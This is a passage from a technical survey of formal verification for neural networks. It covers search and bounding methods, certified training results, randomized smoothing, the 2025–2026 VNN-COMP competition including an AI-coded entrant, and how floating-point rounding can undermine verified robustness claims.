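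Clause learning, a technique from SAT solvers, is meant to avoid some of this repetition. Suppose the verifier rules out counterexamples in a part where neurons 1 and 3 are active and neuron 2 is inactive. If the proof didn't use the state of neuron 3, no counterexample anywhere can have neuron 1 active and neuron 2 inactive. The verifier records this as a clause. Whenever neuron 1 is active in a later part, the verifier can then set neuron 2 to active without a split.

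In *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, Ehlers (2017) already used such clauses in Planet to infer the states of further neurons. NeuralSAT combines clause learning with modern bounds on the neurons. For the 40 copies, however, the bounds can't close a part until the search has split at least 14 neurons, so each clause learned from a closed part excludes at most one in 16,384 activation patterns.

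Cutting planes can do more, because they tighten the bounds themselves. The previous section derived the inequality a1 + a2 ≤ x1 + 1 for the small network. A verifier can give it a multiplier, as beta-CROWN does for a split:

y ≤ a1 + a2 + β·(x1 + 1 − a1 − a2).

With β = 1, the right-hand side is x1 + 1, which is at most 2. Adding one such inequality for each of the 40 copies lowers the first bound from 120 to 80 and proves the specification without any splits. Finding useful inequalities is difficult in a network whose structure is less obvious.

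GCP-CROWN adds general cutting planes to bound propagation in this way, and can take them from an integer-programming solver. BICCOS derives cutting planes from parts that the search has already closed. If s = 1 for an active neuron and s = 0 for an inactive one, the clause about neurons 1 and 2 becomes the inequality s1 + (1 − s2) ≤ 1, which the verifier can use while computing bounds. α,β-CROWN includes both GCP-CROWN and BICCOS.

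### Clipping the input set

Clip-and-Verify, which α,β-CROWN added in 2025, applies the input shrinking from the previous section to the open parts of a search. In the first table, the part z1 ≥ 0 had the bound y ≤ 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 1. A counterexample to y ≤ 2.5 therefore needs 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 > 1.5. Since neither input exceeds 1, x1 must be above 2/3 and x2 must be above 0. On this smaller box, z2 is at least −1/3 and at most 1, and the new bound is

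y ≤ 1.75·x1 + 0.25·x2 + 0.25 ≤ 2.25.

The part closes without a split on z2. Clipping works for both input and ReLU splits. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, its developers report that it reduced the problem size and total running time by more than 50% for networks that certify the stability of a control system. Clipping does nothing at the start for the 40 copies, because high values of x1 in the other copies can offset a low value in one.

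### Other nonlinear functions

A ReLU becomes linear after one split, but a curved function never does. GenBaB extends branch and bound to curved functions by splitting their input ranges. For example, the straight line joining the ends of the graph of z² between z = −1 and z = 1 lies up to 1 above the graph. After a split at 0, the lines for the two halves lie at most 0.25 above it, and each further halving divides the error by four. Repeated splitting can make the error arbitrarily small but never zero, so the verifier may not finish if the specification holds with no margin. Wang and colleagues also note that completeness is hard to guarantee for such functions.

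For a curved activation such as the sigmoid, the verifier has to choose where to split a neuron's input range as well as which neuron to split. The sigmoid curves upwards below 0 and downwards above it. If its input lies between −2 and 4, a split at 0 separates the two shapes, while a split at the midpoint, 1, leaves both in the part from −2 to 1.

### The order of the search

The order in which a verifier examines open parts matters mainly when the specification is false, because a single counterexample ends the search and a good order can reach one early. A proof has to close every part, so changing the order saves little. Bunel and colleagues always picked the part with the worst bound, because that bound allowed the largest violation of the specification. Reluplex and Planet had no comparable rule.

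A bad bound can also come from a loose relaxation, so newer methods use other evidence as well. ACT, an entrant in the 2026 competition, uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method from game-playing programs that divides effort between promising branches and rarely tried ones. Its other sources of evidence include randomised searches for counterexamples.

### Where the search runs out

At 1,760 parts per second, the method can process about 6.3 million parts in an hour. If no part closes early, that covers a full tree only 21 splits deep. A GPU twice as fast would add one level, but a large image classifier can have thousands of unstable neurons. The method therefore depends on closing most parts near the top of the tree, which requires a first bound already fairly close to the limit.

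GPU memory is another constraint because it limits how many parts can be processed at once. Wang and colleagues processed 1,024 parts at a time for the three networks in the speed test, but only 10 for a larger convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and 8 for a residual network. The list of open parts also takes up memory, and their algorithm stops without an answer when the list reaches a set length.

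The settings also need tuning. Optimising the hidden bounds together with the final bound reduced the average time on Base from 140 to 118 seconds, but increased it on Deep from 5.2 to 5.7 seconds. For some small fully connected networks, Wang and colleagues spent up to 80% of the available time on integer programs for the hidden bounds before they began to split, an approach they considered impractical for larger networks. Users also have to choose the batch size, the splitting rule, the number of gradient steps and whether to add cutting planes.

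In VNN-COMP, developers choose these settings for their own tools, so other users may get worse results from the same software. SuperSimple's developer gives the difficulty of configuring leading verifiers as one reason for entering a tool with so few parts. NeuralSAT's developers say their tool runs on all kinds of competition problems without tuning. A program can also choose the settings automatically by trying many on sample problems and keeping those that solve the most. This takes extra computation at the start, and the chosen settings may work poorly on networks or perturbation radii that differ from those in the samples.

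## Training networks so that they can be verified

Branch and bound needs fairly tight initial bounds. Ordinary training doesn't tighten them because it only lowers the loss at the training points. Large weights and terms that cancel between neurons don't raise that loss, but they widen the bounds a verifier computes and leave many ReLUs unstable in the box around each point. Certified training includes the bounds in the training objective, so gradient descent tightens them too.

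Adversarial training, which replaces each training point with an adversarial example from the box around it, is not enough to make a network verifiable. In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, De Palma (2026) adversarially trained a seven-layer convolutional network, CNN-7, on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation radius of 2/255, or two brightness steps per pixel. The network classified 88.23% of the test images correctly, and 73.26% also withstood AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks. But with up to 600 seconds per image, a branch-and-bound verifier could prove robustness for only 1.2% of the first 500 images. For a network with the same architecture and certified training, the figure was 64.4% on the same images. For an adversarially trained network on TinyImageNet, a dataset with 200 classes, it was 17.4%. That network's training had penalised large weights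 five times as strongly as the adversarial training on CIFAR-10, which may partly explain why it did better.

### Training on an upper bound

For an image of class k, the margin over another class j is mj(x) = fk(x) − fj(x). The usual loss for classifiers, cross-entropy, depends only on these margins:

L(x) = log(1 + sum over j ≠ k of exp(−mj(x))).

Robust training should minimise the largest value of L in the box around each training point. Finding that value is as hard as verification, so training has to approximate it. An attack finds some point in the box and gives a loss L_adv that may be too low. A verifier's lower bounds on the margins, put into the same formula, give a loss L_ver that may be too high:

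L_adv ≤ largest L in the box ≤ L_ver.

Adversarial training minimises the left side, while the first certified training methods minimised the right side. If L_ver is below log 2 (about 0.693), every margin has a positive lower bound, which proves the image is robust.

Take the small network as a classifier again, with the score y for "high" and a constant score of 1 for "low", so that the margin is y − 1. In the box of radius 0.1 around (0.6, 0), the output is 2·x1. The three losses are:

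| Loss | Margin | Value |
|---|---|---|
| at the data point (0.6, 0) | 0.2 | 0.598 |
| at the attack's result (0.5, 0) | 0 | 0.693 |
| from interval bounds | −0.2 | 0.798 |

The attack found the true worst case, so the last two rows differ only because x2 doesn't cancel in the interval calculation.

Training can remove this error by changing the weights. Suppose the first layer is z1 = x1 + w·x2 and z2 = x1 − w·x2, where w starts at 1. The interval bound on the margin is −0.2·w, so gradient descent on L_ver pushes w towards 0. At w = 0 the bound is exact, and the output in this box is still 2·x1. The ReLUs also stay stable in larger boxes. At a radius of 0.4, z1 ranges from −0.2 to 1.4 when w = 1 but only from 0.2 to 1 when w = 0.

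However, with w = 0 the network computes 2·ReLU(x1) and ignores x2. Its output at (0, −1) falls from 1 to 0, which is wrong if that input should also be "high". Larger networks have more ways to compensate, but tightening the bounds still limits how flexible the function can be.

### Interval training and CROWN-IBP

Sven Gowal and colleagues introduced training with interval bound propagation, or IBP, in 2018. They combined the ordinary loss with the interval loss:

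κ·L(x) + (1 − κ)·L_ver(x).

Training begins with κ = 1 and a radius of 0. κ then falls to 0 and the radius grows to its final value over many passes through the data. Without this gradual start, training is unstable because intervals in an untrained network widen from layer to layer. In 2021, Zhouxing Shi and colleagues shortened the process with smaller initial weights, an extra penalty, and batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside the network.

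CROWN-IBP, which Huan Zhang and colleagues published in 2020, uses tighter bounds. It computes intervals for the hidden neurons, then a single backward substitution for the output. This is much cheaper than full CROWN. During training, the method moves from these bounds to plain intervals by lowering β in

β·(CROWN-IBP bound on the margin) + (1 − β)·(interval bound on the margin).

### Why looser bounds can train better

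Training with interval bounds has usually produced better networks than training with tighter relaxations, even though intervals are the loosest of the common bounds and a tighter bound gives a loss closer to the true worst case. De Palma attributes this to the relative smoothness and continuity of interval bounds.

A bound computed by backward substitution can jump as the weights change. CROWN normally gives an unstable ReLU a lower line of slope 0 if its input range extends further below zero than above, and of slope 1 otherwise. If a tiny change in the weights widens the range from [−1, 0.99] to [−1, 1.01], the slope switches from 0 to 1 and the neuron's lower bound drops from 0 to −1. The gradient does not predict this drop. The interval bound is 0 for both ranges, and interval bounds always change continuously with the weights.

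Interval training also makes the network easier to bound. In the small example, backward substitution gives the exact margin for every w between 0 and 1, so a loss based on it would not push w towards 0. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) cites experiments by Yuhao Mao and colleagues that found a similar effect in real networks, where training with intervals brought the interval bounds closer to the tightest possible ones but training with other relaxations did not.

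The preference for loose bounds may not last. Networks trained with tighter relaxations can represent more functions in a form those relaxations bound exactly. In 2025, Stefan Balauca and colleagues proposed using Gaussian noise to smooth the jumps in the loss, so that training could use tight relaxations.

### Mixing attacks with bounds

Pure interval training restricts the network more than robustness requires. Newer methods therefore use a loss between L_adv and L_ver, and complete the verification with branch and bound after training.

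SABR, which Mark Niklas Müller and colleagues published in 2023, computes intervals over a smaller box of radius τ·ε, with τ between 0 and 1. An attack first finds a point x_adv. The small box is centred as close to x_adv as possible without leaving the full box:

The SABR loss, L_SABR, is the verified loss L_ver computed over a box of radius τ·ε around c′. The centre c′ is the point nearest to the adversarial example x_adv within (1 − τ)·ε of the data point, which keeps the smaller box inside the original box of radius ε.

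MTL-IBP, from a 2024 paper by De Palma and colleagues, combines the two losses directly:

L_MTL = (1 − α)·L_adv + α·L_ver.

In the small example with τ = 0.5, SABR's box has radius 0.05 and centre (0.55, 0), which gives an interval bound of −0.1 on the margin and a loss of 0.744. MTL-IBP with α = 0.5 gives almost the same loss, 0.746. A related method, CC-IBP, averages the margins instead of the losses.

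None of these losses is a guaranteed upper bound. This doesn't affect the soundness of the final result, because a verifier checks the finished network separately.

The best α depends strongly on the radius. For MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10, De Palma used 0.004 at a radius of 2/255 and 0.5 at 8/255. Melis and colleagues varied a similar weight on TinyImageNet. As they reduced it, standard accuracy kept rising, while certified accuracy rose at first and then dropped sharply once the interval loss had too little influence.

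Another way to recover accuracy is to use an adversarially trained network as a teacher. De Palma's CC-Dist trains the certified network to reproduce the activations of the teacher's last hidden layer. Over six runs on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, this raised average standard accuracy from 79.83% to 81.59% and certified accuracy from 63.51% to 64.43%. Melis and colleagues' AD-CERT matches the teacher's output probabilities instead. It replaces L_adv in the MTL-IBP loss with a measure of how much the certified network's probabilities at x_adv differ from the teacher's at the original image.

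### The cost in accuracy

Most papers on certified training report a single network per method, although each method can trade standard accuracy for certified accuracy. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, searched for the best combinations of the two. For each method and radius, they ran three automated searches of 100 training runs each. They compared networks during the search using bounds that are quick to compute, then verified the selected networks with α,β-CROWN.

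The table compares some of their CNN-7 results on CIFAR-10 with those from CTBench, a 2025 benchmark that had already retuned the same methods. Each cell gives standard accuracy, then certified accuracy:

| Method | CTBench, 2/255 | Kaulen and colleagues, 2/255 | CTBench, 8/255 | Kaulen and colleagues, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.49% / 55.99% | 69.18% / 55.99% | 48.51% / 35.28% | 50.98% / 35.35% |
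| CROWN-IBP | 67.60% / 57.11% | 76.33% / 60.94% | 48.25% / 32.59% | 52.47% / 34.41% |
| SABR | 77.86% / 63.61% | 80.15% / 64.44% | 52.71% / 35.34% | 56.06% / 34.26% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82% / 64.41% | 79.87% / 64.54% | 54.28% / 35.41% | 54.18% / 35.27% |

At 2/255, the newer methods are clearly better than interval training. At 8/255, they improve standard accuracy by a few points but barely improve certified accuracy. Part of the apparent progress since 2018 came from poor tuning of the older methods. CROWN-IBP gained almost nine points of standard accuracy at 2/255, and Kaulen and colleagues found that the gradual change from ordinary to certified loss, which later work had dropped, was important for it. Their results also support using loose bounds at large radii, since CROWN-IBP did best at 8/255 when training ended with almost pure interval bounds.

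Some published networks do better than those in the table. The 2026 competition report by Ladner and colleagues describes a CNN-7 trained with MTL-IBP that reaches 83.54% standard and 66.04% certified accuracy at 2/255, compared with 79.21% and 65.08% for AD-CERT. At 8/255, the competition network reaches 57.19% and 35.49%, and AD-CERT reaches 53.69% and 35.84%. SortNet, which uses an architecture with a Lipschitz constant of 1 instead of ReLUs, had already reached 54.84% and 40.39% at this radius. De Palma suggests that ReLU networks may have a fundamental limitation at 8/255.

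At 8/255, even the competition network misclassifies 43% of unaltered test images. Adversarial training reduces accuracy much less. Melis and colleagues' teacher networks had 88.67% standard accuracy at 2/255 and 73.55% at 8/255, about 9 and 20 points more than their certified students. On simple images, certified training loses almost no accuracy. On MNIST, with changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, interval training alone reached 98.52% standard and 94.00% certified accuracy after retuning.

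These percentages are probably somewhat too high, because researchers in this field commonly tune their settings on the test images. Kaulen and colleagues did the same for comparability, but repeated the CIFAR-10 searches using a fifth of the training images for tuning instead. The results on the test images were almost always worse, though some of the drop may come from training on fewer images.

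Small differences between methods mean little. Kaulen and colleagues treat results within 0.5 percentage points as similar because repeated training runs varied by up to that much. Differences in setup can change results by more than this. When Melis and colleagues ran CC-Dist with their own teacher and settings, it certified 59.80% at 2/255, while De Palma's best-known network certified 64.60%.

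### Verification time as the new bottleneck

Pure interval training produces networks that fast bounds can largely verify. Networks trained with the mixed methods need branch and bound much more, especially at small radii. The original MTL-IBP network for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 had a certified accuracy of 51.35% with bound propagation alone and 63.24% with a complete verifier. At 8/255 the difference was less than one percentage point.

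Ladner and colleagues report how α,β-CROWN performed on six MTL-IBP networks, with 10,000 test images per network and a limit of 1,000 seconds per image:

| Dataset and radius | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 658 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 1,433 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 134 |
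| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 132 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 236 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 401 |

Of the 60,000 problems, 2,994 timed out, and these took about 830 hours of computation. The wide network for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 had the highest timeout rate, 14.33%. If it is robust on all of its undecided images, its true robust accuracy is 74.61%, compared with at most 72.62% for the narrower network. The wide network could therefore be more robust, even though its certified accuracy is almost six percentage points lower.

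Researchers who only want to compare training methods can use shorter time limits. Kaulen and colleagues reduced the limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds on CIFAR-10 without changing which networks offered the best combinations of accuracy. At 2/255, this cut the verification time for their MTL-IBP networks from 1,311 to 208 hours. They recommend that future training methods aim for networks that can be verified quickly, rather than using ever longer searches to certify a few more images. A shorter limit doesn't help a user who needs a proof for one of the undecided images.

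### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing avoids layer-by-layer bounds and works with much larger networks, but its guarantee is probabilistic. It turns a classifier f into a smoothed classifier, which returns the class that f chooses most often when Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to the input. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter showed in 2019 that if f chooses this class with probability at least p > 0.5, no change of Euclidean length below σ·Φ⁻¹(p) can change the smoothed classifier's answer, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, this radius is about 1.16. Because p has to be estimated by sampling, they used 100,000 noisy copies of each image and allowed each certificate a 0.1% chance of being wrong. They applied the method to ResNet-50, an ImageNet classifier with about 25 million parameters. The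 certificate covers the smoothed classifier, not f itself, and every prediction requires many runs of the network. De Palma notes that the method is most effective for Euclidean distance. To cover a box of radius 8/255 around a CIFAR-10 image, the Euclidean radius would have to be about 1.74.

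## How far verification scales: the competition record

Certified accuracies usually come from researchers who run a verifier on their own networks. VNN-COMP runs many tools on the same instances under common rules, so its results show more broadly what verifiers can handle.

### The rules

The organisers run every tool on rented Amazon servers of equal cost. A team can choose a machine with 64 virtual processors and no GPU, or one with fewer processors and a GPU with 16 or 24 gigabytes of memory. Developers choose their tools' settings before the organisers publish the final instances, which a program generates from a random seed.

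A benchmark is a set of related instances, and whoever proposes it sets the time limit for each instance. The limits in one benchmark should total no more than six hours, although two benchmarks in 2026 exceeded this.

A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points and a wrong answer loses 150, so guessing raises a verifier's score only if more than about 94% of the guesses are right. In 2026, NeuralSAT correctly settled 963 of the 1,080 instances in one benchmark but scored zero because the organisers penalised 86 of its other answers.

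The organisers then rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100, and add up each tool's scores. A benchmark with 12 instances therefore counts as much as one with 1,080, and a tool can score 100 on a benchmark it mostly fails to solve if no other tool does better.

### From 2020 to 2026

According to its website, VNN-COMP grew out of a workshop at the 2019 AAAI Spring Symposia. The first edition followed in 2020. Since 2021, all networks have come in the ONNX format and all specifications in VNN-LIB. The organisers increased the penalty for wrong answers after 2022.

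In 2024 the organisers split the competition into two tracks. The teams vote on the proposed benchmarks, and those supported by at least half of the participants form the regular track. Any other benchmark with at least one vote goes into the extended track. In 2025 the organisers dropped the bonus for fast answers, so a correct answer now earns the same points however long the tool takes within the time limit.

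The last two editions compare as follows:

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked tools | 7 | 13 |
| Tools run on a GPU machine | 4 | 10 |
| Regular benchmarks | 16 | 24 |
| Extended benchmarks | 9 | 6 |
| First place | α,β-CROWN | α,β-CROWN |
| Second place | NeuralSAT | Vibecheck |
| Third place | PyRAT | PyRAT |

All seven tools from 2025 returned in 2026. PyRAT moved from a machine without a GPU to one with a GPU and stayed in third place. nnenum still ran without a GPU and fell from sixth to eleventh. Ladner and colleagues note that the best tools in both years combined bound propagation on GPUs with branch and bound.

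The rankings don't measure how much verifiers have improved, because the benchmarks change from year to year. Some have stayed for several years, but not always in the same form. The CIFAR-100 benchmark, for example, keeps only two of the four networks it had in 2022. The organisers are considering a fixed set of benchmarks for tracking progress between editions.

### The 2026 results

The regular track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances. A tool that used every time limit in full would have needed 132 hours. These are the results for six of the 13 tools:

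| Tool | Score (of 2,400) | Proofs | Counterexamples | Share of instances settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 93.8% |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 92.1% |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 79.4% |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 78.2% |
| NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,028 | 963 | 59.0% |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 46.0% |

α,β-CROWN settled all the instances in 13 of the 24 regular benchmarks. It also settled all 245 instances in the extended track, but 154 of these answers were counterexamples. They include all 50 instances that test whether an ACAS Xu network is monotone.

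### Why 93.8% overstates what verifiers can do

Almost a third of the regular instances come from safeNLP, a benchmark of sentence classifiers. Its networks have 30 inputs, one hidden layer of 128 ReLUs and about 4,000 parameters. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 1,080 instances, each within the 20-second limit. Without safeNLP, α,β-CROWN's share is still 90.9%, so these small networks account for only part of its high total.

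SuperSimple's results show that many of the other instances were easy too. It ran without a GPU and did no branch and bound, yet it settled 46% of the track's instances. Its gradient attack found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN did. On a benchmark of malware classifiers with up to 1.5 million parameters, it settled 149 of 150 instances.

Proposers also adapt their problems to what current tools can do. MetaRoom, a benchmark of indoor object recognition, includes camera movements as small as a hundredth of a millimetre. The object-detection benchmark replaces most of the YOLOv2 detector with a much smaller network. For a benchmark of networks that speed up database searches, the proposers trained one larger network to replace a tree of networks, because many tools can't handle the step that chooses between branches.

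The teams that enter the competition strongly influence its content. They vote on the regular track, and many of them propose benchmarks. The α,β-CROWN team proposed seven of the 24 regular benchmarks, one of them with outside collaborators. The instances are therefore far from a random sample of the networks that people use, although this doesn't make the ranking wrong.

Some choices make the benchmarks harder instead. For CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, the proposers removed the images that plain CROWN could verify. For the vision transformers, they removed both those images and the ones for which an attack found a counterexample. A tool that settles 80% of such a benchmark would probably settle more than 80% of randomly chosen test images.

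The certified-training benchmark is an even clearer example. It uses the six MTL-IBP networks on which α,β-CROWN had settled 95% of the test images within 1,000 seconds each. Konstantin Kaulen, who proposed the benchmark, chose ten images per network, including three that had timed out and three that had taken between 100 and 1,000 seconds. On these 60 instances, with an average time limit of six minutes, α,β-CROWN settled 63.3%. The networks were the same, so the difference comes from the choice of images and the shorter time limit.

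### Easy and hard benchmarks

The shares of settled instances vary widely between benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Input values | Instances | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | PyRAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| safeNLP | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 | 100% | 100% | 96.9% |
| VGG16 | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 18 | 100% | 88.9% | 83.3% |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 88.5% | 89.0% | 55.0% |
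| CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 80.0% | 79.0% | 59.5% |
| Certified training | – | 3,072 or more | 60 | 63.3% | 55.0% | 26.7% |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 61.5% | 55.5% | 35.0% |

α,β-CROWN failed to settle 209 instances in the regular track. Of these, 190 came from five image-classification benchmarks: the last four in the table and one that the CORA team designed to encourage fast verification, with a limit of about 30 seconds per instance.

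More time would probably settle only some of the unsettled instances. On TinyImageNet, the time limit was 100 seconds, but Vibecheck took at most 39 seconds on any instance it settled, and no tool settled the remaining 22. If difficulty increased gradually, Vibecheck should have settled some instances in the last minute. We would expect such a gap when the search can double in size with each additional split.

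ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer instances, which the table leaves out, including many that no other tool could settle. Each took about one second. This is surprising, because ACT settled only 24.5% of the CIFAR-100 instances. The vision-transformer benchmark is unlikely to expose a false proof, as its proposers acknowledge, because they removed the images with known counterexamples. ACT's result therefore needs independent confirmation before it counts as evidence that vision transformers have become easy to verify.

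### Why parameter count is a poor measure

VGG16, a 2014 image classifier, has 138 million parameters, about 2,000 times as many as either vision transformer in the competition. Yet four tools proved at least 15 of its 18 specifications, while α,β-CROWN left 77 of the 200 transformer instances unresolved.

Most of VGG16's parameters do little to make a proof harder. Its first fully connected layer takes 25,088 inputs and has about 103 million parameters, but it has only 4,096 of the network's 13.6 million neurons. Multiplying by such a large matrix takes time and memory, but only the unstable ReLUs that follow it can create new cases in the proof.

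The specifications also differ greatly. Some let a single pixel of the image change, while others let all 150,528 input values change. VGG16's first layer uses three-by-three-pixel filters, so a single pixel can affect the layer's output at no more than nine of the 50,176 positions in the image, and the neurons at all other positions stay constant. The effect spreads to more neurons in later layers, but the verifier starts with very little uncertainty.

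α,β-CROWN proved 15 of the specifications in 9 to 26 seconds each, but took 1,051 to 1,103 seconds for each of the other three, which probably allow many more pixels to change. The average time limit was 1,200 seconds. Vibecheck was the only other tool to prove any of these three, and it proved one in 1,059 seconds.

In the transformer benchmark, by contrast, every specification allows all 3,072 input values to change by up to 1/255. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and uses attention to combine information from them. Attention multiplies quantities that all depend on the input, which makes it harder to bound than a ReLU layer. The proposers therefore kept the networks small, with two or three layers and three attention heads each. They also replaced the usual normalisation with a simpler form. The two networks correctly classify only 59.78% and 62.21% of unaltered CIFAR-10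 images.

VGG16 and the transformers therefore differ in several ways besides their size. Other benchmarks help to separate these effects.

### Free inputs

The small network shows how much the number of free inputs can matter. With both inputs free, the triangle relaxation gives an upper bound of 3 on y. If x2 is fixed at 0, z1 and z2 both equal x1, which ranges from −1 to 1. The upper line for each ReLU is then 0.5·x1 + 0.5, so y ≤ x1 + 1 ≤ 2. This bound is exact, even though both ReLUs are still unstable and the weights are the same.

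Large networks with few inputs are often easy for the same reason. The two-level lattice networks have up to 67 million parameters, many of them zero, but only two inputs. Five tools settled all 32 instances. One of them, SobolBox, bases its "unsat" answers on sampling and optimisation instead of a proof, but with two inputs, sampling can cover the whole square densely. α,β-CROWN also settled 20 of the 21 instances for image generators with up to 68 million parameters and five inputs. SobolBox gave two wrong answers on these.

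A network with few inputs can still be hard to verify. One of the smallest networks in the competition, with 275 parameters and six inputs, comes from a stability problem for a simulated quadrotor, a drone with four propellers. Each specification covers a ring of the drone's possible states instead of a small box around one state. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 80 instances, but no other tool proved any within the time limit of about half a minute. PyRAT, which settled every ACAS Xu instance, found eight counterexamples here and no proofs.

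### Unstable neurons

The SAT ReLU benchmark, which encodes logic formulas, isolates the effect of unstable neurons more clearly. Its networks have no more than 35,000 parameters, but every hidden ReLU is unstable because each input can take any value from 0 to 1. NNV found a solution for all 50 satisfiable formulas but couldn't prove that any of the 50 unsatisfiable formulas had no solution. ACT proved this for one formula and PyRAT for 39. Four tools, including NeuralSAT, settled all 100 instances.

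Relusplitter, the tool that adds unstable neurons to existing networks, also has its own benchmark. Its proposers tripled the time limit for the rewritten networks. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 120 instances, while PyRAT settled 94 and Bright 82. The leading tools therefore handled the extra unstable neurons on these fairly small networks, but the results don't show whether they could do so on large image classifiers.

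### The perturbation radius

Verifiers can handle a large number of inputs when the radius is small. In MetaRoom, the camera movement can alter any of 5,376 input values, and the networks have up to 7.4 million parameters, but a movement of a hundredth of a millimetre changes the image very little. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and Bright each settled 99 of the 100 instances, 93 of them with a proof.

A larger radius makes proofs harder but counterexamples easier to find, so the hardest instances often have intermediate radii. The traffic-sign benchmark uses binarised networks, in which most weights are either −1 or 1. Its 45 instances combine three networks, three images for each, and five radii from 1 to 15. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36 of them, and no tool proved any of the other nine.

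Judging by the order of the published results, eight of those nine have the smallest radius. For one image, α,β-CROWN apparently took 5.5 seconds to find a counterexample at radius 3 and 2.3 seconds at radius 15, while the instance with radius 1 was left unsolved. Either that specification is true and too hard to prove, or it has a counterexample that is hard to find. α,β-CROWN still scored 100 on this benchmark, although it proved none of the specifications.

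### Training

The CIFAR-100 networks are the closest in the competition to a standard modern image classifier. The larger one is almost identical to ResNet-18, a common design with about 20 layers. α,β-CROWN proved 127 of the 200 specifications and found 33 counterexamples.

However, the proposers had trained these networks with CROWN bounds in the loss, so the result is much less surprising and doesn't carry over to a ResNet-18 with ordinary training. Branch and bound could certify only 1.2% of test images for the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network in De Palma's experiment, even though that network had far fewer layers. How a network was trained can therefore matter more than its depth or parameter count.

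### Vibecheck

Vibecheck came second in its first year, with 97% of the winner's score. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University developed it over two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. They call it "vibe-coded", meaning that a language model wrote the code from their instructions.

Most of Vibecheck's methods were already well known. It combines bound propagation, zonotopes, star sets, integer programming and optimised slopes for the ReLU relaxations. It also has a branch-and-bound solver for GPUs, which Wehbe and Bak call "maybe new". They entered it in all the benchmarks, and the organisers recorded no incorrect answers from it in the regular track.

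Wehbe and Bak also belong to the team behind nnenum, which came eleventh. Vibecheck settled 3,108 regular instances and nnenum 1,378. But nnenum ran without a GPU and its team entered it in only about half of the benchmarks, so these totals are not a fair comparison of AI-written and human-written code.

The task probably suited an AI programming assistant. The main algorithms were published, several leading tools were open source, and many benchmarks from earlier years were available. A developer could run each new version on these benchmarks, compare its answers with those of other tools, and immediately see which changes helped.

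Vibecheck did better than α,β-CROWN on only two regular benchmarks. On TinyImageNet it settled one more instance. On SoundnessBench it settled six fewer but came out ahead because α,β-CROWN lost 150 points for a wrong answer. On the benchmarks that were hardest for both, Vibecheck settled fewer instances than α,β-CROWN, with 33 to 38 on certified training, 111 to 123 on vision transformers, and 22 to 36 on traffic signs. Two people working with an AI assistant brought Vibecheck close to α,β-CROWN, the leading verifier, within two months, but it settled very few instances that α,β-CROWN could not.

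## Whether a verified answer can be trusted

VNN-COMP counts an "unsat" answer as correct unless another tool produces a valid counterexample, because the organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance. A false proof can therefore go unnoticed on instances that no other tool can settle. Even a correct proof usually applies to a network that computes with exact real numbers, while the program in use rounds its results.

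### Exact numbers and rounded ones

Most networks run in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits (about seven in single precision) and rounds after every operation. For the small network at (1, 0.25), a computer that keeps only two significant digits and rounds halves up would round z1 from 1.25 to 1.3 and leave z2 at 0.75. It would then round their sum, 2.05, to 2.1. This output violates y ≤ 2, even though the network satisfies that specification in exact arithmetic. The specification y ≤ 2.5 still holds, because its margin is much larger than the rounding error.

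The order of operations also affects the result. Near 100,000,000, neighbouring single-precision numbers are 8 apart, so adding 1 has no effect. Starting from 100,000,000, adding 1 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, but subtracting first gives 1. A neuron may add up hundreds of products, and libraries for different processors add them in different orders. The same weights can therefore produce slightly different outputs on different machines.

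In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) showed that these differences can invalidate a verified claim. They trained small convolutional networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and verified them with MIPVerify, the integer-programming tool by Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake. They changed the brightness of 32 verified test images from each dataset until MIPVerify could only just prove robustness for each image. Then they searched the box around each new image for an input that the running program misclassified.

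They repeated the search for five implementations of convolution, two for ordinary processors and three for GPUs. Of the 320 combinations of image and implementation, 82 produced a misclassified input inside a region that MIPVerify had verified as safe. The implementation based on the Winograd algorithm, which is faster but less precise, failed in 32 of its 64 cases. The other four failed in 8 to 18 cases each.

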